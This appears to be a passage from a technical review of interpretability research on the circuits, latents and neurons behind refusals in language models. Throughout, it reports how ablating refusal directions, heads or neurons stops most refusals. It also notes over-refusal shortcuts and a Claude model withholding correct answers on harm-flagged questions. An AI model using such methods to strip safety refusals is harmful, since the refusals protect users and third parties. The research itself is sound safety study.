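*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) proposes a head whose role is even less visible, because it adds almost nothing itself to the score of "Sorry" or any other refusing word. On this account, the model first represents that a topic is sensitive. The head, called the gate, sits in the middle layers and then triggers later heads, called amplifiers, which strengthen the push towards refusal.

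Frank ran the full analysis on three models, with 120 pairs of sensitive and matched harmless prompts. The Qwen3 8B prompts concerned politics that China censors, while those for Phi 4 mini and Gemma 2 2B concerned harmful requests. The analysis had four steps:

1. Score every head by how much it adds directly to refusing words, relative to the start of a normal answer.
2. Weaken a direction for sensitive content in candidate heads and measure the effect.
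3. Swap the output of the leading candidates between paired prompts, in both directions.
4. Remove the proposed gate and measure what later heads write.

Steps 2 and 3 measure refusal indirectly. Frank took the beginning of the model's answer to the harmless prompt and measured how unlikely that text was after the sensitive prompt. A swap has an effect if it makes the text more likely after the sensitive prompt or less likely after the harmless one.

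In Qwen3 8B, the first step ranked a head from the last layer highest. The proposed gate, in layer 17, ranked 292nd of 1,152 and stood out only when Frank swapped the outputs of ten candidates in step 3. However, attribution did find the gate when Frank scored heads along a direction for sensitive content instead of by their effect on output words. The gate then ranked second among all the heads up to layer 17. The first step missed it because the attribution target was the output, which is too far downstream of the gate.

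| Model | Layer of gate | Gap closed by harmless output in sensitive prompt | Gap opened by sensitive output in harmless prompt | Later heads weakened by removing gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi 4 mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The swap effects are small. The effect in Qwen is only 1%, though it is very unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random reversals of the data produced one as large. In a check on 20 pairs, removing the gate from Qwen also weakened later heads more than removing any of ten random heads at a similar depth did.

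In each of the three models, one later head pushed harder towards refusal after Frank removed the gate. In Phi 4 mini, it was the head Frank names as the top amplifier. That head may have compensated for the missing gate, as backup heads do in GPT-2. Either way, it doesn't behave like an amplifier that needs the gate to activate it.

Disabling the gate hardly reduced refusals. Human annotators judged 33 replies from Phi 4 mini in each condition. They counted 33 refusals with no heads disabled, 32 with the gate disabled, and 8 with ten heads disabled across several layers. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling even the larger set of heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29, according to an automated check. Frank says the gate is a trigger and not a complete refusal mechanism, but "gate" still seems too strong a word for a head whose removal leaves nearly every refusal in place.

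Without any intervention, Qwen3 8B refused only 9 of 120 political prompts, and it refused consistently on just one topic, the Tiananmen Square protests. A head found in this model by comparing sensitive with harmless prompts might therefore have as much to do with evasive or one-sided answers as with refusals.

Frank also searched nine other models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, for candidate heads. These searches did not include step 4, so they provide no evidence of a cascade in those models. In Llama 3.3 70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation, the strongest effect of a single head in step 2 was weaker in the larger model, possibly because larger models divide the same function among more heads.

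A separate search that takes less compute compares what each head writes along a fixed direction when the same request appears in plain text and in an altered form. Altering the form weakened the signal that normally reaches the gate. The comparison also ranked highly some heads that Frank had never tested by swapping, including three in layer 16 of Phi 4 mini and one in layer 31 of Qwen3 8B. These heads are candidates for later experiments, because a change in what a head writes doesn't establish that the head affects the reply.

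### How an added vector changes the reply

*What Drives Representation Steering?* adds a refusal vector at a middle layer and traces which later components carry its effect to the words of the reply. It obtains the vector in three ways: by taking the usual difference in means, by training on replies that show the desired behaviour, and by training on pairs of contrasting replies.

To find the circuit, researchers compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and scored connections at each word of the reply where the two runs would have diverged. They then steered the model while holding all but the highest-scoring connections at their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on word scores in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B.

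The researchers compared the three kinds of vector in Gemma and Llama. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, whereas a random circuit twice the size carried less than 10%. These results suggest that quite different vectors can cause refusal through largely the same circuit. However, the team added every vector at the same layer, so the results don't show that vectors added at other layers would use that circuit too.

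The researchers then blocked parts of that mechanism one at a time and measured how much this reduced the steering's effect, averaging over three models and two sets of requests.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Changes to where heads look (QK) | 8.83% |
| All changes to what heads copy (OV) | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45.17% |

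For the first row, at every step, researchers ran the model without steering, stored its attention weights, and used them in the steered run. Steering lost little of its effect on average, though the loss reached 15% for harmful requests in Llama 3.2 3B. The vector works mainly by changing what attention heads copy and depends little on changing which tokens they attend to.

Part of this follows from adding the same vector s at every token. In the simplified formula, the score that decides how much token i attends to token j becomes:

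(xᵢ + s)ᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + s) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + sᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK s + sᵀ W_QK s

The last two terms are the same for every token j. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so these terms cancel, and only sᵀ W_QK xⱼ can redirect attention. Normalisation and the encoding of word order make the cancellation inexact in real models.

QK circuits may therefore still matter in ordinary refusals, despite the frozen-attention result. A real harmful request differs from a harmless one at particular words, and a head has to attend to those words to carry the information forward. An added vector is already present at every token, so no head has to move it from one token to another. The result is thus compatible with detection heads that attend to the word "bomb", and with the attention shifts that Leong and colleagues saw in the chat template.

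The researchers also passed the steering vectors through individual OV circuits and looked up which vocabulary words the results favoured. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, these included "prohibition" and "forbidding", and the words were similar for all three vectors. When the team looked up one of the trained vectors directly, without passing it through an OV circuit, it favoured only unrelated fragments. The researchers selected the examples from each head's top 20 words, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

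The team used gradients to pick the numbers that mattered in each steering vector and set the rest to zero. This removed about 85% of the numbers in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B, yet the vectors kept most of their effect. The remaining numbers in the three kinds of vector overlapped more than expected by chance. Deleting numbers at random was also fairly harmless up to about 40%, so the vectors carry the signal with some redundancy.

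### Which layers build the direction

Siu and colleagues studied the components that write the refusal direction before the layer where they measured it. They ablated the direction from the outputs of chosen attention and MLP layers, looking for a small set that would stop about as many refusals as ablating it from the residual stream.

The researchers started with all the upstream components and discarded them one at a time, leaving sets of 10 to 13, or 28% to 48% of the total. Ablating the refusal direction from these components alone was 88% to 101% as effective as ablating it in the residual stream. The sets accounted for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, so a refusal can apparently fail even when much of the signal remains.

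Ablating the refusal direction from the discarded components had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi 4 mini, but it was 17.8% as effective as the full intervention in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% as effective in Qwen3 4B. The team takes this to mean that the last two models represent refusal more redundantly.

In all four models, the components were so redundant at the start of the search, when nearly all of them were still in the set, that leaving out any one made almost no difference. Individual components mattered only after the team had discarded many others. A component's importance in these experiments therefore depends on which others the researchers intervene on at the same time, and the final set is one of several that would work. When the team broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared every time.

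Intervening on only part of the network also did less damage. Full ablation in Phi 4 mini reduced accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K. The smaller intervention, which also ignored about half of the numbers in each activation, reduced accuracy by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Arditi and colleagues saw much smaller losses in their 13 models, so Phi may be unusual, but the result is a warning that a direction ablated to stop refusals can also carry much that is unrelated to refusal.

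The team presents the success with half of the direction's entries as evidence that the direction is sparse. It kept the largest entries until they accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the entries. An arbitrary direction would give a similar result. If a vector's entries are normally distributed, the largest 55% account for 95% of its squared length.

As a control, the team rotated the direction at random, and the rotated direction had little effect on refusals. But rotating the direction without rotating the activations produces a random direction, which would be expected to have little effect whether or not the team ignored half of the entries. The cuts of 85% to 96% in *What Drives Representation Steering?* are better evidence that a small part of a refusal vector produces most of its effect.

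### Early heads and middle heads

Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction backwards through the heads' OV circuits, from a middle layer to the first, in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. This gave them a direction for scoring each head, including early heads that might contribute only through later ones. The trace leaves out MLP layers, and the algorithm as published also omits the part of the residual stream that bypasses the heads at each layer.

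Researchers compared three kinds of input: harmless requests, harmful requests that the models refused, and reworked versions of those harmful requests, which the models answered. In both models, two groups of about 20 heads responded differently to the reworked requests. One group, mostly in the first four layers, became less active, while the other, mostly in layers 5 to 12, became more active even though the model was no longer refusing. Vicuna 13B showed a similar pattern in *Representation Engineering*.

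Suppressing the early group on plain harmful requests stopped most refusals in both models, while suppressing random heads stopped few. The intervention pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal by a fixed amount rather than resetting them to their values on harmless requests. The result shows these heads can control refusal, but the change may have been larger than any an ordinary request produces. Suppressing the other group reduced average activation in the middle layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so most of the activity that persists must have other sources.

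The researchers did not trace a path from one group to the other and leave that to future work.

### One circuit or several routes

These studies use different models, prompts and units, which makes their lists of components hard to compare. But some of the lists fit together surprisingly well when the studies share a model. Three of the studies use Gemma 2 2B.

| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | Finding | Study |
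|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | Attention and MLP layers write the refusal direction | Siu and colleagues |
| 13 | Removing one head weakens two of three later heads | Frank |
| 15 and 16 | The two weakened heads are also important for steering | Frank; *What Drives Representation Steering?* |

The last row shows the most striking match. Two studies using different methods singled out the same two of the model's 208 heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. The layer 16 head is the one that favoured "prohibition" and "forbidding". In Phi 4 mini, Frank's proposed gate is in layer 13, and the attention part of that layer is one of only two attention layers in the set that Siu and colleagues identified.

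The studies seem to describe successive stages of a common process, in which earlier layers build a signal that later heads turn into the wording of a refusal. Each stage probably contains many components that can partly replace one another, since disabling Frank's heads in Gemma hardly reduced refusals, and Siu and colleagues had to intervene on 13 of 27 upstream components in the same model.

The two Llama models fit this pattern less well. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the detection heads' outputs with neutral ones closed only 0.7% of the gap, yet suppressing the early group that Yin and colleagues found stopped nearly all refusals. The two teams may have found different heads, since one chose them by where they attend and the other by what they write. The interventions also differed in strength, so if the groups turned out to be largely the same, the obvious explanation would be that pushing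 a head beyond its normal range has effects that substituting a normal value does not.

The search itself can also make lists differ. Frank found that about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th in the second step changed with the choice of prompts, while the top three stayed the same. A search that stops once it has enough components will also leave out others that could do the same job. Two teams could therefore publish different circuits for the same model and both be right about what their components can do.

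To settle whether the groups of components found in the two studies belong to one chain or are parallel routes, researchers would need to disable each group separately and then both together, using the same model and prompts. If the groups belong to one chain, disabling a second group should add little once disabling the first has stopped the signal. If they are parallel routes, disabling either alone should leave many refusals in place, and disabling both should stop far more.

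## Evidence from sparse features and single neurons

An attention head or MLP layer handles many subjects, so finding one that contributes to refusal reveals little about what information it passes on. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller units that might each represent a single concept, such as disease or fraud. Some train a second network to break activations into such units. Others study the model's own MLP neurons, which much of the field had abandoned as too hard to interpret.

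### How a sparse autoencoder learns its latents

A model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, probably by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It can work because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them again. Its encoder converts an activation z into a long list of strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

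z = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed vector v and a strength f that changes from token to token. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Suppose one latent has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another has (0, 0, 1). If b and ε are zero, the activation (1.2, 1.6, 5) is 2 times the first vector plus 5 times the second, and every other latent has a strength of zero.

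Researchers train the SAE on activations from a large body of text, adjusting it to reduce both the size of ε and the number or total strength of the active latents. If they reduced only ε, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and no single latent would need a meaning of its own. The dictionaries are large. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used public SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer, eight for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation.

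Nothing in this training refers to refusal or any other named concept. Researchers add the labels afterwards, usually by collecting the passages where a latent is strongest and asking a language model what they have in common. A label is therefore a hypothesis about what makes the latent active. It doesn't cover the many passages where the latent is weakly active, or describe how the latent affects the model's output.

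### Tracing the refusal direction back to earlier latents

The April 2024 post on the refusal direction left open how a model computes that direction from the words of a request. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early latents that feed into it in Gemma 2 2B. They chose requests that the model answers but that they expected to lie close to the boundary, such as "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". Their method had four steps:

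1. Measure R = r̂ · x, the strength along the refusal direction at layer 15 and the last template token.
2. Compute the gradient g of R at layer 5 for every token of the prompt.
3. Score each latent by g · v, where v is its vector, and add up the scores over all the tokens.
4. Add high-scoring latents to the prompt's tokens at layer 5, one at a time, and read the reply.

If g · v is 0.2 at some token, adding one unit of the latent there should raise R by about 0.2. Like attribution patching, this estimate extrapolates from a tiny change to a large one, so the fourth step is needed to confirm the ranking. In that step, the team added each latent at about its highest recorded strength.

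The top five latents for the hugging request related to sexual content, sexual violence, domination, pursuit and military attack. The team published replies for the first three.

| Added to the prompt | Gemma's reply to the hugging request |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Advice on context and culture |
| Sexual content | Refuses to generate sexually explicit content |
| Sexual violence | Refuses to plan a harmful hug and lists helplines |
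| Domination | Refuses because hugging without consent is assault |
| The refusal direction | Refuses, citing consent and cultural differences |

The latents with the most negative scores included those for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which fit an innocent reading of a hug. Results for two other requests were similar. When the team added a "scam" latent to a question about getting paid by a client, Gemma refused to explain how to scam people. When they added the refusal direction instead, Gemma also refused, but conceded that charging for a service is legitimate. The latent seems to change how the model interprets the request, whereas the direction produces a refusal with no clear reason.

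A reader of the post objected that models appear to decide to refuse first and write a justification afterwards, so the wording of a refusal is only circumstantial evidence about its cause. The measurements of R are better evidence, because the top latents raised R a great deal, most at strengths of 10 to 30, while randomly chosen latents had less effect.

Even so, the experiment only shows what could trigger a refusal. The score in step 3 uses a latent's vector but not how strongly the latent activates on the prompt, so an inactive latent can rank first. Gemma answered the plain hugging request with friendly advice, and the sexual-content latent may not have affected that response. To find the latents behind an actual refusal, researchers would need prompts that the model refuses. Lee and colleagues suspected that R would already be near its ceiling on such prompts, so the gradient would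 provide little information.

They also acknowledge that three hand-written prompts are not representative, and that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily, as a layer that was neither too early nor too close to layer 15. Adding the scores over all tokens may hide which word mattered.

### Two latents with doubtful labels

A question about a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium turned up two latents whose labels did not make their meaning clear. The automatic label for latent 11415 was "references to incidents involving protests and law enforcement", which has no obvious connection to bacteria. The researchers read the passages themselves, found that the latent was most active after words related to death, and renamed it accordingly. Adding this latent made Gemma refuse and warn that mishandling bacteria can be fatal.

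Latent 2213 had the label "phrases involving complex causes and effects, particularly in scientific or medical contexts". The label doesn't explain why the latent would push towards refusal, and the researchers listed the latent as uninterpretable. A reader who went through its examples suggested that it marks the end of phrases about a complicated process with a terrible outcome, such as cancer or poisoning. This would account for the high score, but it is another hypothesis drawn from the same kind of evidence. Testing it would mean writing new sentences with and without terrible outcomes, predicting where the latent becomes active, and checking those predictions.

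### Separate latents for harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues studied prompts that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse. They shortlisted latents whose vectors point roughly the same way as the refusal direction, then ranked them by attribution patching. To test the chosen latents, they suppressed them and had a classifier judge whether the replies were harmful. Attribution patching without the shortlist did much worse, because it depends on the first word of the reply and often picked irrelevant latents. Choosing latents only by their similarity to the refusal direction was enough in Llama but not in Gemma.

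The team repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the list for every category, while others were specific to some categories. Suppressing the common latents stopped many more refusals than suppressing the specific ones, even when the specific latents came from the same category as the requests. In Llama, suppressing the specific latents had little effect. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the specific latents represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and affect the reply only by activating the common latents, which control refusal more directly.

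The experiment's design partly guarantees that result. Whenever the researchers suppressed one group of latents, they froze the other at its original values. If the specific latents act through the common ones, freezing the common ones blocks their effect, so the specific latents will look weak even if they are normally important.

Another of the team's tests measures that route. They suppressed latents for harm and checked whether the latents for refusal became weaker.

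| Model | Refusal latents suppressed | Same, random latents | Drop in probability of opening with "I" | Same, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The comparison with random latents makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though the evidence against it is weaker for Llama, where random latents also had some effect. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and adds evidence that one influences the other.

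Two choices limit how far these results generalise. The researchers compared their methods for finding latents on the same requests they had used to choose the latents, because they wanted to explain individual refusals rather than predict new ones. They also used SAEs trained on base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Earlier work found that such SAEs transfer well to chat models, and the team checked this, but the SAEs could still lack a latent for something that fine-tuning introduced.

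### Latents that stay dormant

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models for sets of latents whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. They started with latents close to the refusal direction and pruned these to a minimal set. To find other latents that interact with this set, they then used a factorisation machine, a statistical model that assigns a weight to each latent and each pair of latents. They report evidence of redundant latents that remain dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed.

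A hypothetical example shows why such latents are hard to find. Latent A adds 3 to the refusal signal and keeps latent B switched off. Removing B alone changes nothing because B is already off. Removing A alone lets B switch on and add 3 instead, so the model still refuses. A researcher who tests the latents one at a time will conclude that neither matters, but removing both would stop the refusal.

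Methods that analyse a single normal run also miss dormant latents, because they usually estimate a latent's contribution by multiplying its strength by the gradient, and a dormant latent's strength is zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the same problem with the backup heads of GPT-2.

This result helps explain why researchers keep finding components that can start a refusal but aren't necessary for it. But a latent that switches on after an ablation isn't always a backup. Removing several latents produces activations that the model rarely encounters, and the SAE may represent these with latents that have no role in ordinary refusals. To count as a backup, a latent should also keep the refusal going when it switches on, and removing it then should end the refusal.

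### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most refusal studies use small, open models. But Anthropic can study the activations of its own commercial models, and its researchers have traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first developed on an 18-layer model. It produces an attribution graph, a map of how information flows from the words of one prompt to one word of the reply.

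The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute that computes similar outputs from sparse units much like latents, which Anthropic calls features. The graph contains the prompt's tokens, the features that are active on that prompt, and the likely next words. Each connection has a weight:

weight = strength of the source feature × effect of one unit of it on the target

If a "weapons" feature has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to a "harmful request" feature, the link between them has a weight of 2. To keep these effects linear, the researchers hold the model's attention weights at their values from the original run. A graph therefore shows what the attention heads carried from one token to another, but not why they attended to those tokens. It also leaves out inactive features.

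In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours, including refusals of requests about bombs. The overall route from request to refusal was similar for a direct request and a disguised one. Features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which raised the score of "I" as the first word. This resembles the chain from harm to refusal that Yeo and colleagues proposed for two much smaller models.

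The two earlier graphs contained features specific to making a bomb, but the researchers found none in a further graph on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research. The refusal there seemed to follow almost entirely from the word "bomb", with a weak contribution from "make". This kind of shortcut could help explain over-refusal, since a harmless question can contain the same word. But each graph describes one prompt, so we can't tell from a few graphs how common the shortcut is.

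### How a refusal feature can hide a correct answer

A November 2025 Anthropic study of multiple-choice questions focuses on attention weights, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. For *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement and 48.1% correctly with it. Like the forbidden-word experiment on Llama 2, this isn't refusal in the strict sense. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

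The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the model lost track of which answer was right, but a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right one in about 93% of cases. The second was that the model selected the right answer and reversed it at the last moment. The attention heads that normally fetch the answer would then still have attended more to the right one, but often they did not. This left the third explanation, that something interfered with those heads.

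If both tokens' activations are sums of features, an attention score is also a sum. It has one term for each pairing of a feature on the token that is looking (the query) with a feature on the token it looks at (the key):

score = Σ f_q f_k (v_qᵀ W_QK v_k)

Here f_q and f_k are the strengths of a query feature and a key feature, and v_q and v_k are their vectors. A positive term increases attention to the key token, and a negative term reduces it. Goel and colleagues found that two pairings of query and key features mattered most. In the first, a query feature for needing an answer combines positively with a key feature for correct answers. In the second, a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers something else, combines negatively with key features for harm.

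With invented numbers, the scores for the two answers might look like this:

| Pair of features | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Needing an answer × correct answer | +4 | +1 |
| Refuse and redirect × harm | −5 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | 0 |

If the head attended only to these two tokens, it would give 27% of its attention to the right answer and 73% to the wrong one. Without the second row, the right answer would get 95%. The refusal feature lowers the score of whichever answer looks more harmful, which here is the right one, and never acts on the "correct answer" feature.

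The measured interactions fit this account. On one of these heads, the interaction between the refusal feature and the harm feature was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features, while the interaction between the refusal feature and the "correct answer" feature was negligible. Steering against the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%, as did a narrower intervention that changed only the query side of some heads in the middle layers.

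Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce this result, because guessing between two answers gives about 50%. Experiments that stop refusals lack this safeguard. The query-side result also shows that changing which tokens the heads attend to can matter a good deal. It hardly mattered in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, which added the same vector at every token, whereas here the harm features differ between the two answers.

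Other tests only partly supported the account. Making the wrong answer appear more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, as the account predicts. In the invented example, changing the −1 in the second row to −4 would put the right answer ahead again. Weakening the harm feature on the right answer should also have raised accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that several harm features, spread over many layers, may contribute. They also found that the part of the activation their dictionary failed to rebuild interacts with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out.

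The accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would give. It could mean that the two signals often cancelled out, or that the model reliably withheld the right answer to half of the questions and answered the rest normally. The base model stayed at 100%, so the behaviour must have appeared during later training. The researchers also found signs of the same interaction when users describe medical symptoms or ask for a fake invoice.

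### Refusal in the model's own neurons

SAEs take effort to train and leave part of each activation unexplained. MLP neurons avoid both problems because they are already parts of the model. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is the traditional objection to using them, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions based on MLP neurons can still be as sparse as those based on SAE latents.

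In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research looked for refusal neurons in eight chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ranked neurons by the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts and kept the top 0.1%, excluding neurons that are highly active on nearly every prompt. Ablating the selected neurons lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 34% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5 7B. Average MMLU accuracy across the models stayed within one point of its original value.

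The abstract gives the reduction as more than half, but in two of the eight models it was only 44.0% and 35.6%. The refusal rates come from a keyword search for refusal phrases. When a language model instead scored the replies for compliance, scores rose by an average of 31% for Qwen but only 6% for Llama, so many of the Llama replies that no longer contained a refusal phrase may still not have been very helpful.

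A second table in the paper gives different figures for the same models. With no intervention, Llama 3.2 1B refuses 90% of the prompts in one table and 43.4% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of prompts they used to find the neurons. That number could change the results after ablation, but not the refusal rate of an unmodified model, so something else in the set-up must have differed.

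The team mainly compared the chat models with base models. The same search found neurons with similar activation differences in the base models, also in the late layers, but ablating or amplifying them changed the content of the text and did not produce refusals. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart into a gate for refusal. That is plausible, but most of the base models refused so rarely that ablation had few refusals to remove. In Qwen2.5 72B, the base model that refused most, the refusal rate fell from 35.4% to 21.2%, a relative fall of 40%, which is close to the 44.0% in one of the chat models.

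These experiments also do not show that the neurons can start a refusal. The paper's example of amplification uses a request for lock-picking instructions, which the chat models already refused. Amplification made one model's refusal firmer and the other's reply repetitive. Amplifying the neurons on a harmless request would be a better test.

Nous Research also published an interactive display of 200 of these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, those with the largest differences. Its *Refusal Circuit* describes them as 0.087% of the model's MLP neurons, spanning 21 layers, while its *Model Neuroscience* gives 0.044% and 15 layers. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, so 0.044% is correct. The higher figure results from counting only 16 layers, the number the paper wrongly gives for this model. Both layer counts may be right, since the neurons lie between layers 11 and 31,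 a range of 21 layers, some of which may contain none of them.

The display ranks neurons by the size of the difference in activation and doesn't account for the vector each neuron writes, so a neuron's rank doesn't measure its individual effect on refusal. Suppose one neuron's activation is 10 higher on harmful prompts, but each unit adds only 0.01 along the refusal direction, for a contribution of 0.1. Another neuron's activation is only 1 higher, but each unit adds 2, so it contributes twenty times as much despite ranking far lower. Ablating the whole group shows that some of its neurons matter, but not which ones.

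### Why a ranking needs an intervention

Researchers sometimes judge a ranking of neurons by its stability, meaning whether different samples of text give nearly the same order. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether stable rankings are also correct. They use "neuron" to mean one row of a weight matrix, in attention as well as MLP layers, which is broader than the usual definition. They set the chosen rows to zero, without further training, and measured the effect.

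In their first test, they removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important for ordinary text. If a ranking is right, the model should still work fairly well without those rows. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

| Method in Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removal |
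|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights and inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable methods were by far the worst. Once the rows that these methods ranked as unimportant were removed, Llama 3 predicted text less well than if it had given each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The other methods estimate how much each row contributes to the output, either from gradients or by passing a score back through the layers. Their rankings vary more but are much more accurate. Stability only shows that a method measures something consistently, which is easy to do with the size of a neuron's activation.

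In the second test, on refusal, the researchers looked for rows that push towards compliance more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and set a small share of them to zero to see whether the model would refuse more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the contribution-based methods raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model mistakenly refused at most 8% of the matching harmless requests. Ranking rows by mean activation instead lowered refusal of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. That ranking was stable, but it had picked out rows that support refusal instead of rows that hold it back.

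To check whether the choice of layers explained the result, Eswar and colleagues also zeroed randomly chosen rows, keeping the number in each layer the same. The model then refused 26.4% of requests involving crime on average, compared with 92.6% when relevance propagation had chosen the rows. For medical requests, the figures were 0.3% and 76.8%. The effect therefore depended on which rows were zeroed, not just on which layers they were in. For medical and legal requests, however, the researchers had to zero up to about 10% of all rows, which left the model unable to solve arithmetic problems.

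The selective effect was also weaker on harder prompts. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points even in the more successful cases. The team chose rows by the first word of the reply and scored replies with a classifier that responds to refusal phrases, so a model that had only learned to begin like a refusal might be counted as refusing. They consider this explanation unlikely because the effect carried over to a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm.

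Two methods that both increased refusal chose largely different rows. The overlap, measured as the rows on both lists divided by the rows on either, was 3% to 6%, compared with 0.5% for random lists. Eswar and colleagues take this to mean that 3 to 6 of every 100 top rows are shared, but for lists of equal length the number is about 6 to 11. They infer that refusal is redundant, and connect this to the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The redundancy seems well supported, but the connection is less certain, because different rows may all contribute to a single direction. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that any set of rows is necessary for refusal.

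Unlike the ranking Nous Research used, the mean-activation ranking doesn't compare harmful with harmless prompts, so its failure isn't direct evidence against the refusal neurons. Herring and colleagues tested their group of neurons by ablation. It would be useful to add the control from this audit, which ablates the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

### Reading neurons by what they write

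Confidence in single neurons grew in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be summarised briefly. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts that researchers may work out part of what a neuron does but doubts that they can guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may have a further role in combination with others. Dormant latents are an example of this in refusal.

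In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", which its automatic label doesn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A supposed refusal neuron should therefore also be checked for what it adds to the output, because one that responds to weapons may add information about weapons and nothing about declining.

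In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with a neuron's output vector worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. If harm and refusal are separate signals, detecting harmful text is only the first stage of a refusal. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining. This agrees with what Herring and colleagues propose for refusal, but the fine-tuned models had learned hidden or harmful behaviours, so the comparison supports that proposal only by analogy.

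## Comparing refusal across post-training methods

Studying one finished chat model can show which components produce a refusal, but not how they came to do so. The architecture (the number and arrangement of layers and heads) may make some components more likely to take on that role. Pretraining may already have produced a mechanism for refusing, or fine-tuning may have built one. To separate these explanations, researchers change one factor and keep the rest fixed. They compare a base model with its chat version to see what fine-tuning changed, and they fine-tune one base model by several methods to see how much the method matters. If a pattern appears under every method in one model but not in another, it probably comes from the architecture or the pretraining.

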